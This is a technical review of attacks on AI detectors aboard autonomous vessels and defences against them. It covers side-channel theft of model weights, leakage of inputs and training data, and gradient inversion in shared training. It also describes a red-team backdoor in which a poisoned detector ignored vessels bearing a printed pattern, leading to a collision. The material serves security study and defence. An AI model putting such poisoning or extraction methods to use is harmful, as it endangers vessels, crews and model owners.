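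The attack is feasible because the attacker can test one weight at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, but four weights together have about 4.3 billion combinations. After recovering one layer, the attacker calculates its outputs and uses them as the known inputs to the next. Real recordings contain noise from the chip's other activity. As a rule of thumb, the number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.01 requires about 100 times as many recordings as a correlation of 0.1.

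### Microcontrollers

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) recovered weights, layers and activation functions from small networks on 8-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers. In *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (2022), Joud, Moëllic and colleagues at CEA targeted the Cortex-M7, a faster 32-bit design. They refined each weight step by step and tested the method on simulated and real recordings. They did not claim a complete extraction, and described the biases as a critical remaining problem.

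In 2023, the French defence company Thales demonstrated an attack that used a chip's electromagnetic emissions to make an image classifier read a 7 as a 5. The company's press release, *Physical hacking*, says the emissions revealed the AI's secret parameters. The demonstration probably used the method from a 2023 paper by Coqueret and colleagues, who worked at Thales. Their later paper says this method recovers the model's confidence scores and requires a profiling device, so the press release may overstate what the attack obtained.

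The later method of Coqueret and colleagues does recover weights on a Cortex-M7, but without guessing them one by one. A unit with a ReLU activation is off when its weighted sum is negative and on when it is positive, and the electromagnetic signal shows whether two inputs put it in the same state. The attacker adjusts the input until the unit is just about to switch, where

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+b=0$$

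Each switching point gives one equation, and enough equations give the weights up to a common factor. For example, if a unit with two inputs switches at (2, 0) and at (0, 1), its two weights and its bias are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −2.

The software on the chip already used a ReLU that always takes the same time to run, which *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes as a defence against timing attacks. But this ReLU copies the sign of the sum into 32 identical bits, which probably makes positive and negative sums easier to distinguish in an electromagnetic recording.

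The method copied a network with 1.72 million parameters at 93.2% fidelity. It also copied a shortened version of MobileNet, a design for small devices, which had 5,234 parameters, at 88.4% fidelity. Most of the error in the MobileNet copy came from the last layer, which has no ReLU. Replacing that layer with the original raised agreement to 99.56%.

However, these complete extractions assume that every electromagnetic measurement gives the right answer. In tests with real recordings, covering 12 units, a single recording was right 85.9% of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 comparisons, so only 0.2% of the points would be correct at that rate. A majority vote over 13 recordings would raise the success rate per comparison to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96.1%. The larger network's weights take up about 6.9 megabytes, but the board has only 2 megabytes of flash,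 so the network would need extra memory to run there.

Even with perfect measurements, stealing the MobileNet took about 400,000 queries and stealing the larger network took about 67 million. At 30 queries a second, that is under four hours for the MobileNet and 26 days for the larger network. With 13 recordings per query, the MobileNet would take two days and the larger network 11 months.

### Graphics chips and other accelerators

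Chips that do many multiplications at once are harder to attack because each calculation adds noise to measurements of the others. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights from the first two layers, but only for filters with one input and one output channel. The TPUXtract attack (2025) on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, targets the model's architecture instead of its weights.

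BarraCUDA, another 2025 attack, recovered weights from the graphics processor of an Nvidia Jetson Nano. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack took around 15 million recordings over ten days. The attacker had a probe close to the chip, knew the model's architecture and could choose its inputs.

*Kraken* needed far fewer recordings on the newer Jetson Orin Nano because it modelled the combined power use of a group of parallel calculations. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Horvath and colleagues give two different averages for the number of recordings needed, 100,000 and 300,000, and in one case about 10,000 were enough. They set three of every four inputs to zero so that each result depended on one weight. To do the same on a camera, an attacker would have to feed exact pixel values to the chip.

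The researchers also measured a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090, from a metre away through glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of eight weights and was trying to find the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three trials. The recordings therefore revealed some information about that weight, but far less than an attacker would need to steal a model, and the researchers say the attack is not yet practical.

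### Deep networks and noise

Qaiss and colleagues tested how much of a complete, trained network the correlation method could recover. They simulated the recordings, which let them remove all the noise and then add it back.

| Simulated target | Weights | Noise | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer image network | 550,000 | None | 5,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | 9.7 million | None | 20,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
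| ResNet-18, 21 layers | 11 million | None | 200,000 | Extraction incomplete |
| EfficientNet-B0, first layer only | 864 | Realistic | 12.24 million | 33.9% of weights exact |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. In deeper layers, the inputs vary less from image to image, which makes it harder to tell the right guess from the wrong ones. Rounding also hides small differences between weights. In the experiments' 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so two guesses that change a sum in that range by much less than this often produce the same stored result.

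A copy doesn't need every weight to be exact, though. If a wrong weight changes a sum from −2 to −1, the ReLU still outputs zero. The copy of the 8-layer network reached the original's accuracy with 5,000 recordings, but even 150,000 did not recover every weight exactly.

Noise makes the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues chose the realistic noise level by reproducing BarraCUDA's conditions and matching its results. At that level, they recovered only 1.74% of the second layer's weights. BarraCUDA had an easier task because its target had random weights and each step used the correct earlier weights instead of the attacker's possibly wrong guesses.

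These results are reassuring for large models with floating-point weights, but less so for the small 8-bit models that suit a vessel's hardware. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer models may be easier to extract, but leave the question open. The *Kraken* target had 8-bit weights, but it was too small to answer the question.

### From a stolen copy to a misclassification

An attacker with a copy of the model can prepare adversarial examples ashore. They can compute how each pixel affects the loss, try thousands of changes on the copy, and present only the finished example to the vessel, so its operator sees no suspicious trial runs. If a fleet uses the same model, a copy from one vessel helps the attacker against all of them.

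Coqueret and colleagues altered images to fool their two copies and then tested those images on the originals. Between 90% and 99% of the attacks also worked on the original, depending on the method and the network. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, a copy made from 5,000 noise-free recordings was as useful for creating such attacks as the exact model, and more useful than a separate model trained on the same public data set. When Qaiss and colleagues recovered only the early layers and trained the rest themselves, they needed less training data, and their adversarial examples worked more often on the original.

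These results all concern digital images changed by at most 5 or 8 brightness steps out of 255. A stolen copy lets the attacker test many more patches in advance, but spray and distance can still spoil a printed patch. Updating the model may also make the copy less useful, although adversarial examples may still work if the update is small.

### Protecting the stored model

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers, in which about half of the proposed defences address theft, compared with a quarter of the attacks. The extraction studies described here mostly recommend defences without testing them, and seldom measure their overhead.

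Encrypting the weights in storage is the obvious first step because it blocks the easiest way to make an exact copy. The processing load depends on when the chip decrypts them. Decrypting a 10-megabyte model once at startup is quick but leaves the weights readable in working memory. Decrypting it for every image at 30 images a second means processing 300 megabytes a second, which could use up much of a small chip's spare processing capacity.

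At startup, secure boot verifies that the software carries the maker's signature, so an attacker cannot simply start the device with a program that copies the memory, but it does not stop someone from removing the memory chip. Trusted execution keeps the model in an isolated part of the processor, where even an intruder who controls the operating system cannot reach it. This isolation does not by itself hide power use or electromagnetic emissions, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that numerous studies have found ways to bypass it.

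Masking protects against side-channel attacks by splitting each weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The chip calculates with each number separately, so neither calculation alone reveals the weight. This at least doubles the number of multiplications, so a detector that takes 20 milliseconds per image would need about 40 and miss a 33-millisecond deadline. An attacker can still combine measurements of the two calculations to recover the weight, although this usually takes many more recordings. According to a 2024 review summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, masking is too demanding for microcontrollers, but secure boot and protection against memory read-out are feasible.

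Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip processes the units of a layer in a new random order each time, so the attacker does not know which unit a signal belongs to. With 64 units, the correlation at any one moment falls to about 1/64, and by the inverse-square rule the attacker needs about 4,000 times as many recordings. Better processing of the recordings can recover part of the lost correlation. Coqueret and colleagues recommend shuffling as a defence against their own attack but did not evaluate how well it works.

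In *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) cut leakage by up to 70% with little extra power in simulations of a brain-inspired chip on flexible film. This may be less protection than it sounds. If the figure means a 70% lower correlation, an attacker would need about 11 times as many recordings, or 11 days of measurement instead of one.

A vessel can also erase its secrets when someone captures it. The quickest way is to delete the short key that decrypts the weights, which works if no decrypted copy remains in memory. Deciding when to delete the key is harder. A switch that detects an opened housing should give fairly few false alarms, but a skilled attacker may avoid triggering it. Deleting the key after lost contact would be risky for an underwater vessel, which may be out of contact for hours. A false trigger would leave the vessel without its detector.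 None of the extraction experiments above used a device that erases itself.

### From open boards to sealed units

The bench experiments gave the attacker a lot of help. The Orin Nano's chip has no metal cover, so a probe can sit right above it. On the Cortex-M7, Coqueret and colleagues added a signal that marked when each ReLU ran, although they argue that an attacker could find the timing without that signal. The attackers also knew the model's architecture, and most of them could feed in any input as often as they liked.

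An attacker outside a vessel under way has almost none of this. A metal housing blocks most of the emissions that the RTX 4090 test relied on, and the scene in front of the camera never repeats exactly. Side-channel theft from a moving vessel therefore looks very unlikely on present evidence.

An attacker who captures or buys a vessel has months instead of minutes and can open the housing. Many commercial units probably contain the same kinds of processor that researchers have attacked on open boards. Sealing adds work and a risk of damage, but once the chip is exposed it leaks as it did on the bench. Other programs running on the chip and a changing clock speed would add noise, though the attacker could offset some of it by buying a second unit to practise on.

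For a commercial vessel, unencrypted weights are the more pressing concern, because a thief can copy the whole model from memory instead of spending ten days recording emissions from the first layer. If encryption and secure boot work properly, the published side-channel results suggest that a small model with 8-bit weights is still at some risk, but none of these studies has shown exact theft of a deep floating-point detector.

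The public studies don't test naval units, so their resistance to model theft is harder to judge. They may well have better tamper protection than a development board, but a state that captures one also has more money and specialists than a university laboratory, and a stronger reason to use the copied model against the rest of the fleet.

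## Bench experiments on disclosure of private data

Besides its weights, a model can leak both the image or sonar recording it is processing and the recordings it was trained on.

The inputs an AI is currently processing are useful to someone who can't see what the vessel sees. A smuggler might want to know whether a patrol vessel's camera has picked out his boat, and a saboteur might want the sonar images from a cable survey. Above water, anyone close enough to hold a probe against the chip could usually look at the same scene. The attack makes more sense underwater, or when the measuring equipment travels with the vessel, for instance in a component that a dishonest supplier has altered. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, assume roughly this kind of attacker, an insider who designs the AI circuit or works for the company that hosts it.

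Training data stay valuable after a vessel stops working. A navy would want to know whether a rival has recorded its submarines' sound signatures, and patrol images could show smugglers which waters the patrols cover. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* lists defence among the fields where attacks on training data matter, along with medicine, biometrics and finance. However, if a captured vessel stores its images as unencrypted files, the captor can open them without using the methods below.

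### An image on a chip's internal bus

*You Only Get One-Shot*, published by Thu, Méndez Real and colleagues in 2023, reports the central experiment of the lecture that the four failures come from. The researchers used a Zynq-7000, a chip that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a block of circuitry that designers can reconfigure for a particular task. The FPGA ran LeNet, a small early image-recognition network, trained on MNIST, a public set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

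The processor sends each image to the FPGA over a bus that carries 32 bits at a time. When a bit on the bus changes, it causes a small electromagnetic pulse, and the pulse shows whether the bit went up or down. If $b_{i,t}$ is the bit on wire $i$ at step $t$, the signal roughly follows

$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left(b_{i,t}-b_{i,t-1}\right)$$

The table shows what one 8-bit pixel contributes when the next pixel replaces it on the same wires.

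| Brightness before and after | Bits before and after | Contribution to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 00000000 to 11111111 | +8 |
| 255 to 0 | 11111111 to 00000000 | −8 |
| 0 to 128 | 00000000 to 10000000 | +1 |
| 127 to 128 | 01111111 to 10000000 | −6 |

A white digit on a black background mostly involves the first two cases. The signal jumps up where the bus enters a stroke, jumps down where it leaves, and stays near zero in between. The attacker therefore needs only a threshold and a single recording to separate foreground from background. Grey pictures are harder because the signal can drop sharply even when a pixel becomes slightly brighter, as in the last row.

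The attacker also has to find the image within the recording. *Bus Electrocardiogram* (Thu, Mendez Real and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, found that characteristic signals mark the start and end of the data.

According to the lecture, a classifier recognised 83.69% of the recovered digits, "vs 89%". The 89% is probably the score on the original images, though the slide does not explain it. A later slide gives the loss as 6%, which matches the relative drop from 89% to 83.69%.

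The researchers scanned the chip with a probe 0.1 millimetres away to find the leak. The threshold method reached only 60% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with more shades of grey. They raised this to 73% by first measuring a similar device to learn what different numbers of changed bits look like. Méndez Real says that the results depend heavily on the data set and that the laboratory is "still a controlled environment".

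### Power use and sensors on the same chip

Wei and colleagues used the circuit's power draw to attack the calculation instead of the bus. The circuit draws little power when the pixels under the first layer's filter do not change from one step to the next. Low power therefore marks the plain background, and the remaining pixels form a silhouette.

They tested this on 500 MNIST digits, using an FPGA board built for power measurements. A classifier recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes with a 3 by 3 pixel filter and 64.6% with a 5 by 5 filter, because one bright pixel anywhere under the filter hides the background around it. The recovered digits look thicker than the originals, and a 1 can look like an 8.

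Pixel accuracy is a poor measure of how much such a picture reveals. In one test, raising the threshold too far lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels only from about 85.6% to 83.3%, while recognition fell steeply. Most of each image is black, so a method can label most pixels correctly even when the digit is unrecognizable.

The attacker needs more preparation to recover shades of grey. Each step of the 3 by 3 filter involves 12 pixels, which have about $8\times10^{28}$ possible combinations. Wei and colleagues first recorded the power use for 300 known images with nine filters and built a table linking power to pixel values. For a new image, they looked up the closest matches and chose values that agreed where neighbouring steps overlapped. Recognition rose to as much as 89%.

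Moini and colleagues (2021) removed the need for physical access by placing their own circuit on the same FPGA. When the AI circuit is under heavy load, the supply voltage dips and signals elsewhere on the chip travel more slowly. The attacker's circuit measures the dip by timing a signal along a chain of components. Méndez Real reports tests on three boards, with up to 3,000 runs of the same image and 65% recognition. Averaging 3,000 recordings cuts random noise by a factor of about 55, but a camera taking 30 frames a second would have to deliver an identical picture for 100 seconds, which it won't do on a rolling vessel.

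Later work avoids the repetition. For the doctoral thesis *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) trained a generative network to turn a voltage recording directly into a picture or a sound. The thesis reports up to 96% recognition from single recordings, even when the attacker practised on another device and on a model with different weights. Recovering sound is relevant to passive sonar, which listens for ships and submarines.

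Another group had less success with the image method, which first appeared in a 2023 paper. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) write that the method needs averaging and that they found it hard to reproduce on anything more complicated than MNIST. The 96% is therefore better read as a best case than as a forecast for harbour scenes.

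### Recovering the class instead of the picture

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker often doesn't need to recover the input image, such as when learning whether a patrol vessel's chip classified it as "submarine" or "no submarine" is enough. In their attack, the attacker records the electromagnetic signal from a similar device as it processes thousands of labelled images, then trains a small network to predict the label from the signal. The attacker needs access to the similar device but doesn't need to know the target's weights or circuit design. Collecting the training recordings took 2 to 30 hours.

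In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack identified the right class for 54.7% to 89.4% of the photographs on a ZCU104, a more powerful FPGA board. The rate depended on the network, and guessing would give 10%.

The attack model reached 96.3% on a Raspberry Pi 3B with its processor slowed down. That is surprisingly high, because Liu and colleagues report that the type of network under attack classified only 72.4% of the photographs correctly, and the attack model had about 9,000 recordings to learn from. This may be because recordings of the same class were close together in time, so the attack model could have learned slow changes in temperature or background noise instead of anything about the photographs. Recording the classes in random order would rule this out.

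*Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) reports another test on the ZCU104, with a weaker result. The researchers used FINN, an open-source tool that builds a separate circuit for each network. The attack identified the class of 43.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. When the researchers trained the attack on one circuit design and tested it on another design of the same network, accuracy mostly fell to about 10% and was 15.3% at best. An attacker who trains the attack on a different circuit design from the one on a vessel may therefore learn almost nothing.

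| Experiment | Attacker's access | Device and data | Recordings per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2018 | Power measurement on the board | Spartan-6 FPGA, digits | 1 for a silhouette, 9 for shades of grey | 81.6% recognised, up to 89% with preparation |
| Moini and colleagues, 2021 | Circuit on the same chip | Three FPGA boards, digits | Up to 3,000 | 65% recognised |
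| Thu, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2023 | Probe at 0.1 mm | Zynq-7000, digits | 1 | 83.69% recognised |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Probe near the board, practice device | ZCU104, small photographs | 1 | Class correct for 54.7–89.4% |
| Meyers, 2026 | Circuit on the same chip, practice device | FPGAs, images and sound | 1 | Up to 96% recognised |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Probe near the board, practice device | ZCU104 with FINN, small photographs | 1 | Class correct for 43.8% |

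The percentages are not directly comparable because some measure whether a classifier can identify a recovered picture, others measure whether the attacker can name its class directly, and tests on digits are much easier than tests on photographs.

### Do the attacks improve?

These experiments are far from recovering images from a ship's camera. The 768 by 384 pixel frame from the LaRS contests has 376 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The silhouette attacks also need a plain background. A thermal image of a boat on a cold, flat sea might come close to having one, but an image with waves, a shoreline or sonar speckle would not.

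The record partly supports the argument that a weak result today is no reason to ignore the risk, because attacks tend to improve. In *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) could recover inputs from one measurement, but assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture. By 2025 an attack no longer needed that knowledge, though it recovered only the class. The targets have also become more realistic. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the emissions of a commercial chip, Google's Coral Edge TPU.

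Researchers have made much slower progress in overcoming the conditions that protect a vessel. Their experiments still place the probe next to an exposed board or start with the attacker's circuit already on the chip. The images they recover are still mostly tiny, and the 2026 failure across circuit designs shows that a method can work well on one design and barely work on another. Attacks on captured or borrowed hardware seem likely to improve, but a captured vessel no longer collects secret data, so the hidden sensor is the main threat to current inputs.

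### Traces of training data in a finished model

Someone who captures a vessel or copies its model can look for traces of the training data. Membership inference asks whether a particular recording was in the training set. It works because a model often fits its training examples better than new ones. If the model gives the correct class a probability $p$, a common measure of its loss is

$$L=-\ln p$$

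A familiar recording with $p=0.99$ has a loss of 0.01, while an unfamiliar one with $p=0.7$ has a loss of 0.36. The attacker guesses that recordings with a loss below some threshold were in the training set.

*A Review of Confidentiality Threats* (2021) describes an even simpler version, which guesses that a recording was in the training set whenever the model's answer is right. Suppose the model is right on 99% of its training recordings and 85% of new ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the guess is correct 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If only one candidate recording in a hundred was in the training set, about 94% of the recordings the attacker identifies as training data are not.

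Stronger attacks use shadow models. The attacker trains models on similar data, records their confidence scores for examples inside and outside their training data, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Some developers add noise to the confidence scores as a defence, but according to the review, attackers have bypassed this with methods that use only the final label.

A navy that has captured a rival's sonar model has its own recordings of its submarine, not any the rival made, so it can only test whether the model seems to recognise that submarine unusually well. The test may be unnecessary if the model's list of classes includes the submarine's type, because that label already shows that the rival has recordings, or at least claims to.

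Reconstruction tries to produce the training data themselves. One method starts with noise and adjusts it until the model is highly confident that it sees a chosen class $c$:

$$\max_x\;\ln P(c\mid x)-\lambda R(x)$$

Here $R$ penalises pictures that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is usually closer to a typical member of the class than to any one training image. That reveals little about a class called "buoy", which covers thousands of different objects. But if a class contains a single ship or submarine, the result may resemble that vessel's actual signature. Wei and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered images from a face recognition system, where each class is one person, and point out that such attacks need full knowledge of the model. A thief who has copied the weights has most of that knowledge.

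### Shared training between ships

Federated learning lets several ships train one model without exchanging their images. Each ship computes how the model's weights should change to fit its own images and sends only those changes ashore. A server averages the changes and returns the new model.

The changes can still reveal the images. Suppose the first layer computes $z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j+b_i$ from the pixels $x_j$, and a ship sends the gradients for one image. By the chain rule,

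$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_j=\frac{\partial L/\partial w_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i}$$

provided the gradient for the bias isn't zero. If that gradient is 0.2 and the gradients for three weights are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, the pixels are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The server, or anyone who can read the message, recovers the picture exactly, without a probe or any noise.

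In practice a ship would average the gradients over many images, and the ratio then gives a weighted mixture of them. But if a unit responds to only one image in the batch, its gradients still reveal that image. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights all over the picture, so this simple division doesn't work. The attacker instead tries to construct an image $x'$ that would produce the gradient $g$ the ship sent:

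$$\min_{x'}\;\left\|\nabla_w L(x')-g\right\|^2$$

This search gets harder when the images are larger, when there are more of them, and when a ship trains for several steps before sending an update. A survey vessel that sends one update after a month at sea therefore reveals less about any single image than one that sends an update after every few images.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. In the simplest version, ship A adds a secret random number to each value it sends, and ship B subtracts the same number, so the numbers cancel in the sum. With only two ships, the method doesn't hide their updates from each other, because each ship can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. If ship B loses its satellite link, the random numbers stay in the sum and spoil it, unless the system can recover them.

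Shared training also lets a dishonest participant harm the others. The thesis by Meyers describes an attack in which one participant's updates raised the shared model's power use by up to 17.41% while largely preserving its accuracy, even though the system added noise to protect privacy. For the underwater vessel with a 2,000 watt-hour battery and a 20-watt AI chip, that increase would shorten a 20-hour mission by about 40 minutes.

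### Protecting inputs and training data

An attacker stealing a model's weights can average thousands of recordings, because the weights stay the same, but one stealing camera images usually gets only one recording of each. This makes some low-overhead defences more useful for protecting images than for protecting weights. For example, if the processor sends the pixels over the bus in a new random order each time, the attacker may learn roughly how many are bright but not where they belong in the image.

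Encrypting the bus would also hide the pattern of changing bits. A colour frame of 768 by 384 pixels is about 0.9 megabytes, so a camera running at 30 frames a second produces 27 megabytes of data to decrypt each second, less than a tenth of the load of decrypting a 10-megabyte model for every frame. But the accelerator has to decrypt the image before processing it, so the attack on the first layer would still work.

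Folding splits a layer's work into smaller portions and runs them one after another on the same circuits. Of the defences, it has the most clearly measured drawback, which is lower speed. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, heavy folding cut the attack's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.6%, still well above guessing, and cut the speed from 3,144 images a second to 241. These images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. If the work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the heavily folded circuit would need about 1.2 seconds for a frame of 768 by 384, so reducing the leak could cause a missed deadline.

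Changing the weights may be cheaper at sea because it needs no extra circuitry on the vessel. Meyers trained networks to keep their power use from revealing the input, which cut the success of reconstruction by about 66%. If the same cut applied to an attack with 96% recognition, roughly a third of the images would still be recognisable. Owners of commercial accelerators can't redesign the chip, and *No TPU Left Behind: Retrofitting Side-Channel Protection into Edge TPUs* (2025) addresses that problem. The most direct defence against an attacker's circuit on the same chip is to keep untrusted circuits off it, which requires a second chip or a careful inspection of everything a supplier delivers.

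To protect training data, developers can weaken membership inference by reducing the gap between a model's performance on its training examples and on new ones. The review describes a method that adds this gap to the training loss, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee. It limits how much any one recording can affect the trained model, usually by capping each recording's influence on the weights and adding noise. In its basic form, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one recording, and any set $S$ of possible models,

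$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

where $M$ is the training procedure. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a recording was in the training set can become at most 62% sure. With $\varepsilon=8$ the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all.

The review reports that privacy protection strong enough to stop membership inference reduced accuracy unacceptably. The loss would probably be worst for rare classes. If a navy has only three recordings of a rival's newest submarine, a model that can't depend much on any one of them will learn its signature poorly. The privacy guarantee also covers one recording at a time, so it is weaker for the submarine as a whole if all three are in the training set. The navy could leave those recordings out of the training data for models aboard vessels it might lose, but then those vessels could not recognise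 the submarine.

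## Tests on real vessels and remote operations centres

Most public evidence about attacks on AI aboard real vessels comes from one group at the University of Plymouth. In the group's first study, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), Mathew Walter, Aaron Barrett, David Walker and Kimberly Tam found that attacks and defences often have different effects at sea than in the laboratory. Walter, Barrett and Tam add in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) that many laboratory attacks target small, low-resolution images. One published attack changes a single pixel, which is 0.1% of a 32 by 32 pixel image but only 0.0003% of a 768 by 384 frame. The attack worked less well on images from a real vessel's camera, and changing 50 pixels had only limited success.

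### A detector that takes over when the link drops

RED-AI, the framework in the second study, is a checklist for a red team, a group that attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The team agrees the scope with the owner, gathers information, attacks the system, reports the weaknesses and suggests fixes, then tests again after the owner makes changes.

The Plymouth group tried the checklist on Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy vessel that lowers probes into the sea to support anti-submarine warfare. Operators in a remote operations centre steer it over a Starlink satellite link. When the link fails, a program called the dropout protection module takes control. It runs YOLOv8, a newer relative of the YOLOv5 detector in the laboratory experiments, on images from the forward camera. Bauza continues its mission unless the detector reports an object, in which case the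 vessel stops and waits for the link to return.

With this fallback, a false detection wastes time, but a missed ship can lead to a collision. While the link works, the module only shows boxes and scores on the operator's screen, so an attacker who hides a ship from the detector also needs the operator to overlook it or the link to drop. Satellite links sometimes drop on their own, and an attacker could try to jam one.

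The group worked in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory with real maritime equipment. Some attacks were too dangerous to try with a large, heavy vessel in a busy port, so the researchers tried them on Yellow Tin, a much smaller craft fitted with the same detector, and kept manual control of the throttle.

### A poisoned model and a crash

In the most serious test, the researchers poisoned the detector's training data. They added a multicoloured pattern to pictures of vessels and changed the labels, so the detector learned not to recognise vessels with the pattern. It behaved normally until they displayed the pattern on a real vessel, which the uncrewed craft then hit. The craft was probably Yellow Tin, because Walter and colleagues give a poisoned model as an example of a test that was unsafe with Bauza.

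The attack began when someone with physical access to a developer's computer, such as a disgruntled employee, plugged in a USB device carrying a program that altered the stored images. The antivirus software in Windows 11 did not detect the program. It also altered the validation and test images, so the detector's accuracy would have looked normal. A person checking the labels could have noticed the change, unlike in the clean-label attack by Lee and Lee.

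The patterns ranged from an A4 sheet to PVC sheets measuring two metres by one. Larger and brighter patterns worked from further away, and the position of the sun also affected the results. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack, but they also weakened normal detection.

The crash is better evidence of danger at sea than the digital experiments, because the attack survived printing, distance and natural light. It shows that the attack can work but not how reliably, because Walter and colleagues do not report how many times they tried it, how often it worked or from how far away. They leave measuring these effects to later research.

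They also built a detector for poisoned images, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. If 100 of 10,000 training images were poisoned, the detector would miss about 29 of them, leaving about 0.3% of the set poisoned. That might still be enough for an attack to work, since Walter and colleagues cite earlier research on a targeted attack that needed less than 0.1%.

Their other attacks on the camera model were digital. Small changes across one image cut the score for a boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the threshold for reporting an object. The researchers consider this attack unlikely at sea, because anyone able to alter a live feed of 60 frames a second could probably take over the steering computer by simpler means.

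A patch on a boat's wheelhouse also hid the boat from the detector. Walter and colleagues regard patches as one of the most likely attacks because an attacker can prepare one without access to the vessel. However, they added this patch to the image digitally rather than printing it. Rain and waves had already reduced the detector's score for the boat to 0.57, so the patch had to lower the score by less than it would on a clear day.

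### Combining camera, radar and AIS

A pattern that fools a camera does not remove a ship's radar echo. The group's third study, *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025), uses this idea in a method called Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR). DFCR runs three small YOLOv8 models, one each for the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS display. Each model reports a position and a score for every contact (a suspected vessel or other object).

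To compare them, the software converts positions on the radar display into positions in the camera picture. It writes a point as $p=(x,y,1)$ and multiplies it by a 3 by 3 matrix $H$:

$$p' = Hp$$

Dividing the first two entries of $p'$ by the third gives the position in the picture. The conversion is imprecise, so the software allows for some error around each point.

Each contact then goes through three checks. The first looks for a matching contact from another sensor, and the second compares their positions. The third compares the ship's size in its AIS message with the size of its radar echo. This should catch an attacker who broadcasts the identity of an oil tanker from the position of a buoy. The final score is

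$$C=\min\left(\max\left(C_0+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k,\;0\right),\;1\right)$$

where $C_0$ is the model's original score, $s_k$ is +1 if the contact passes check $k$ and −1 if it fails, and $\delta_k$ is a fixed amount that the developer chooses.

If each $\delta_k$ is 0.3, a false AIS contact that starts at 0.8 and fails all three checks falls to 0. But the false tanker beside the buoy may pass the first two checks and fail only the third, the size check. The sum is then 1.1, which the formula caps at 1, so the defence raises the false contact's score from 0.8 to 1. Walter and colleagues also give a step-by-step version that caps the score at 1 after every check, which leaves the tanker at 0.7. A developer who uses the formula should give the size check more weight than the other two combined.

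The software shows the operator the score and does not remove low-scoring contacts. This is sensible because some real boats carry no AIS and give a faint radar echo.

### Results of sensor fusion

Bauza recorded the data in Plymouth Sound on several days between 2022 and 2024. The group also held demonstrations at sea, but the published numbers come from these recordings, with the attacks added. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better), which is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

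| Situation | Original models | DFCR | Best rival defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, real contacts | 0.171 | 0.121 | Not tested |
| Altered pixels creating false radar and AIS contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195, JPEG compression |
| Patch creating a false camera contact | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199, adversarial training |
| 1 false radar or AIS signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | Not tested |
| 3 false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | Not tested |
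| 5 false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | Not tested |

DFCR rejected the patches and the single false signals completely, most likely because no other sensor confirmed them. With three or five false signals, DFCR reduced the error by only 20% to 29%, possibly because false radar and AIS contacts were close enough together to confirm each other. The "up to 100%" reduction in the paper's abstract therefore applies to an attacker who fakes only one contact.

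JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image, did better than DFCR against altered pixels. Walter and colleagues object that compression can also erase distant boats and buoys. That is plausible, since such objects cover few pixels, but they did not test compression without an attack, so the size of this loss is unknown. An attacker who can alter pixels can also fake radar and AIS contacts together, because the software combines all three displays into one picture before the models examine it.

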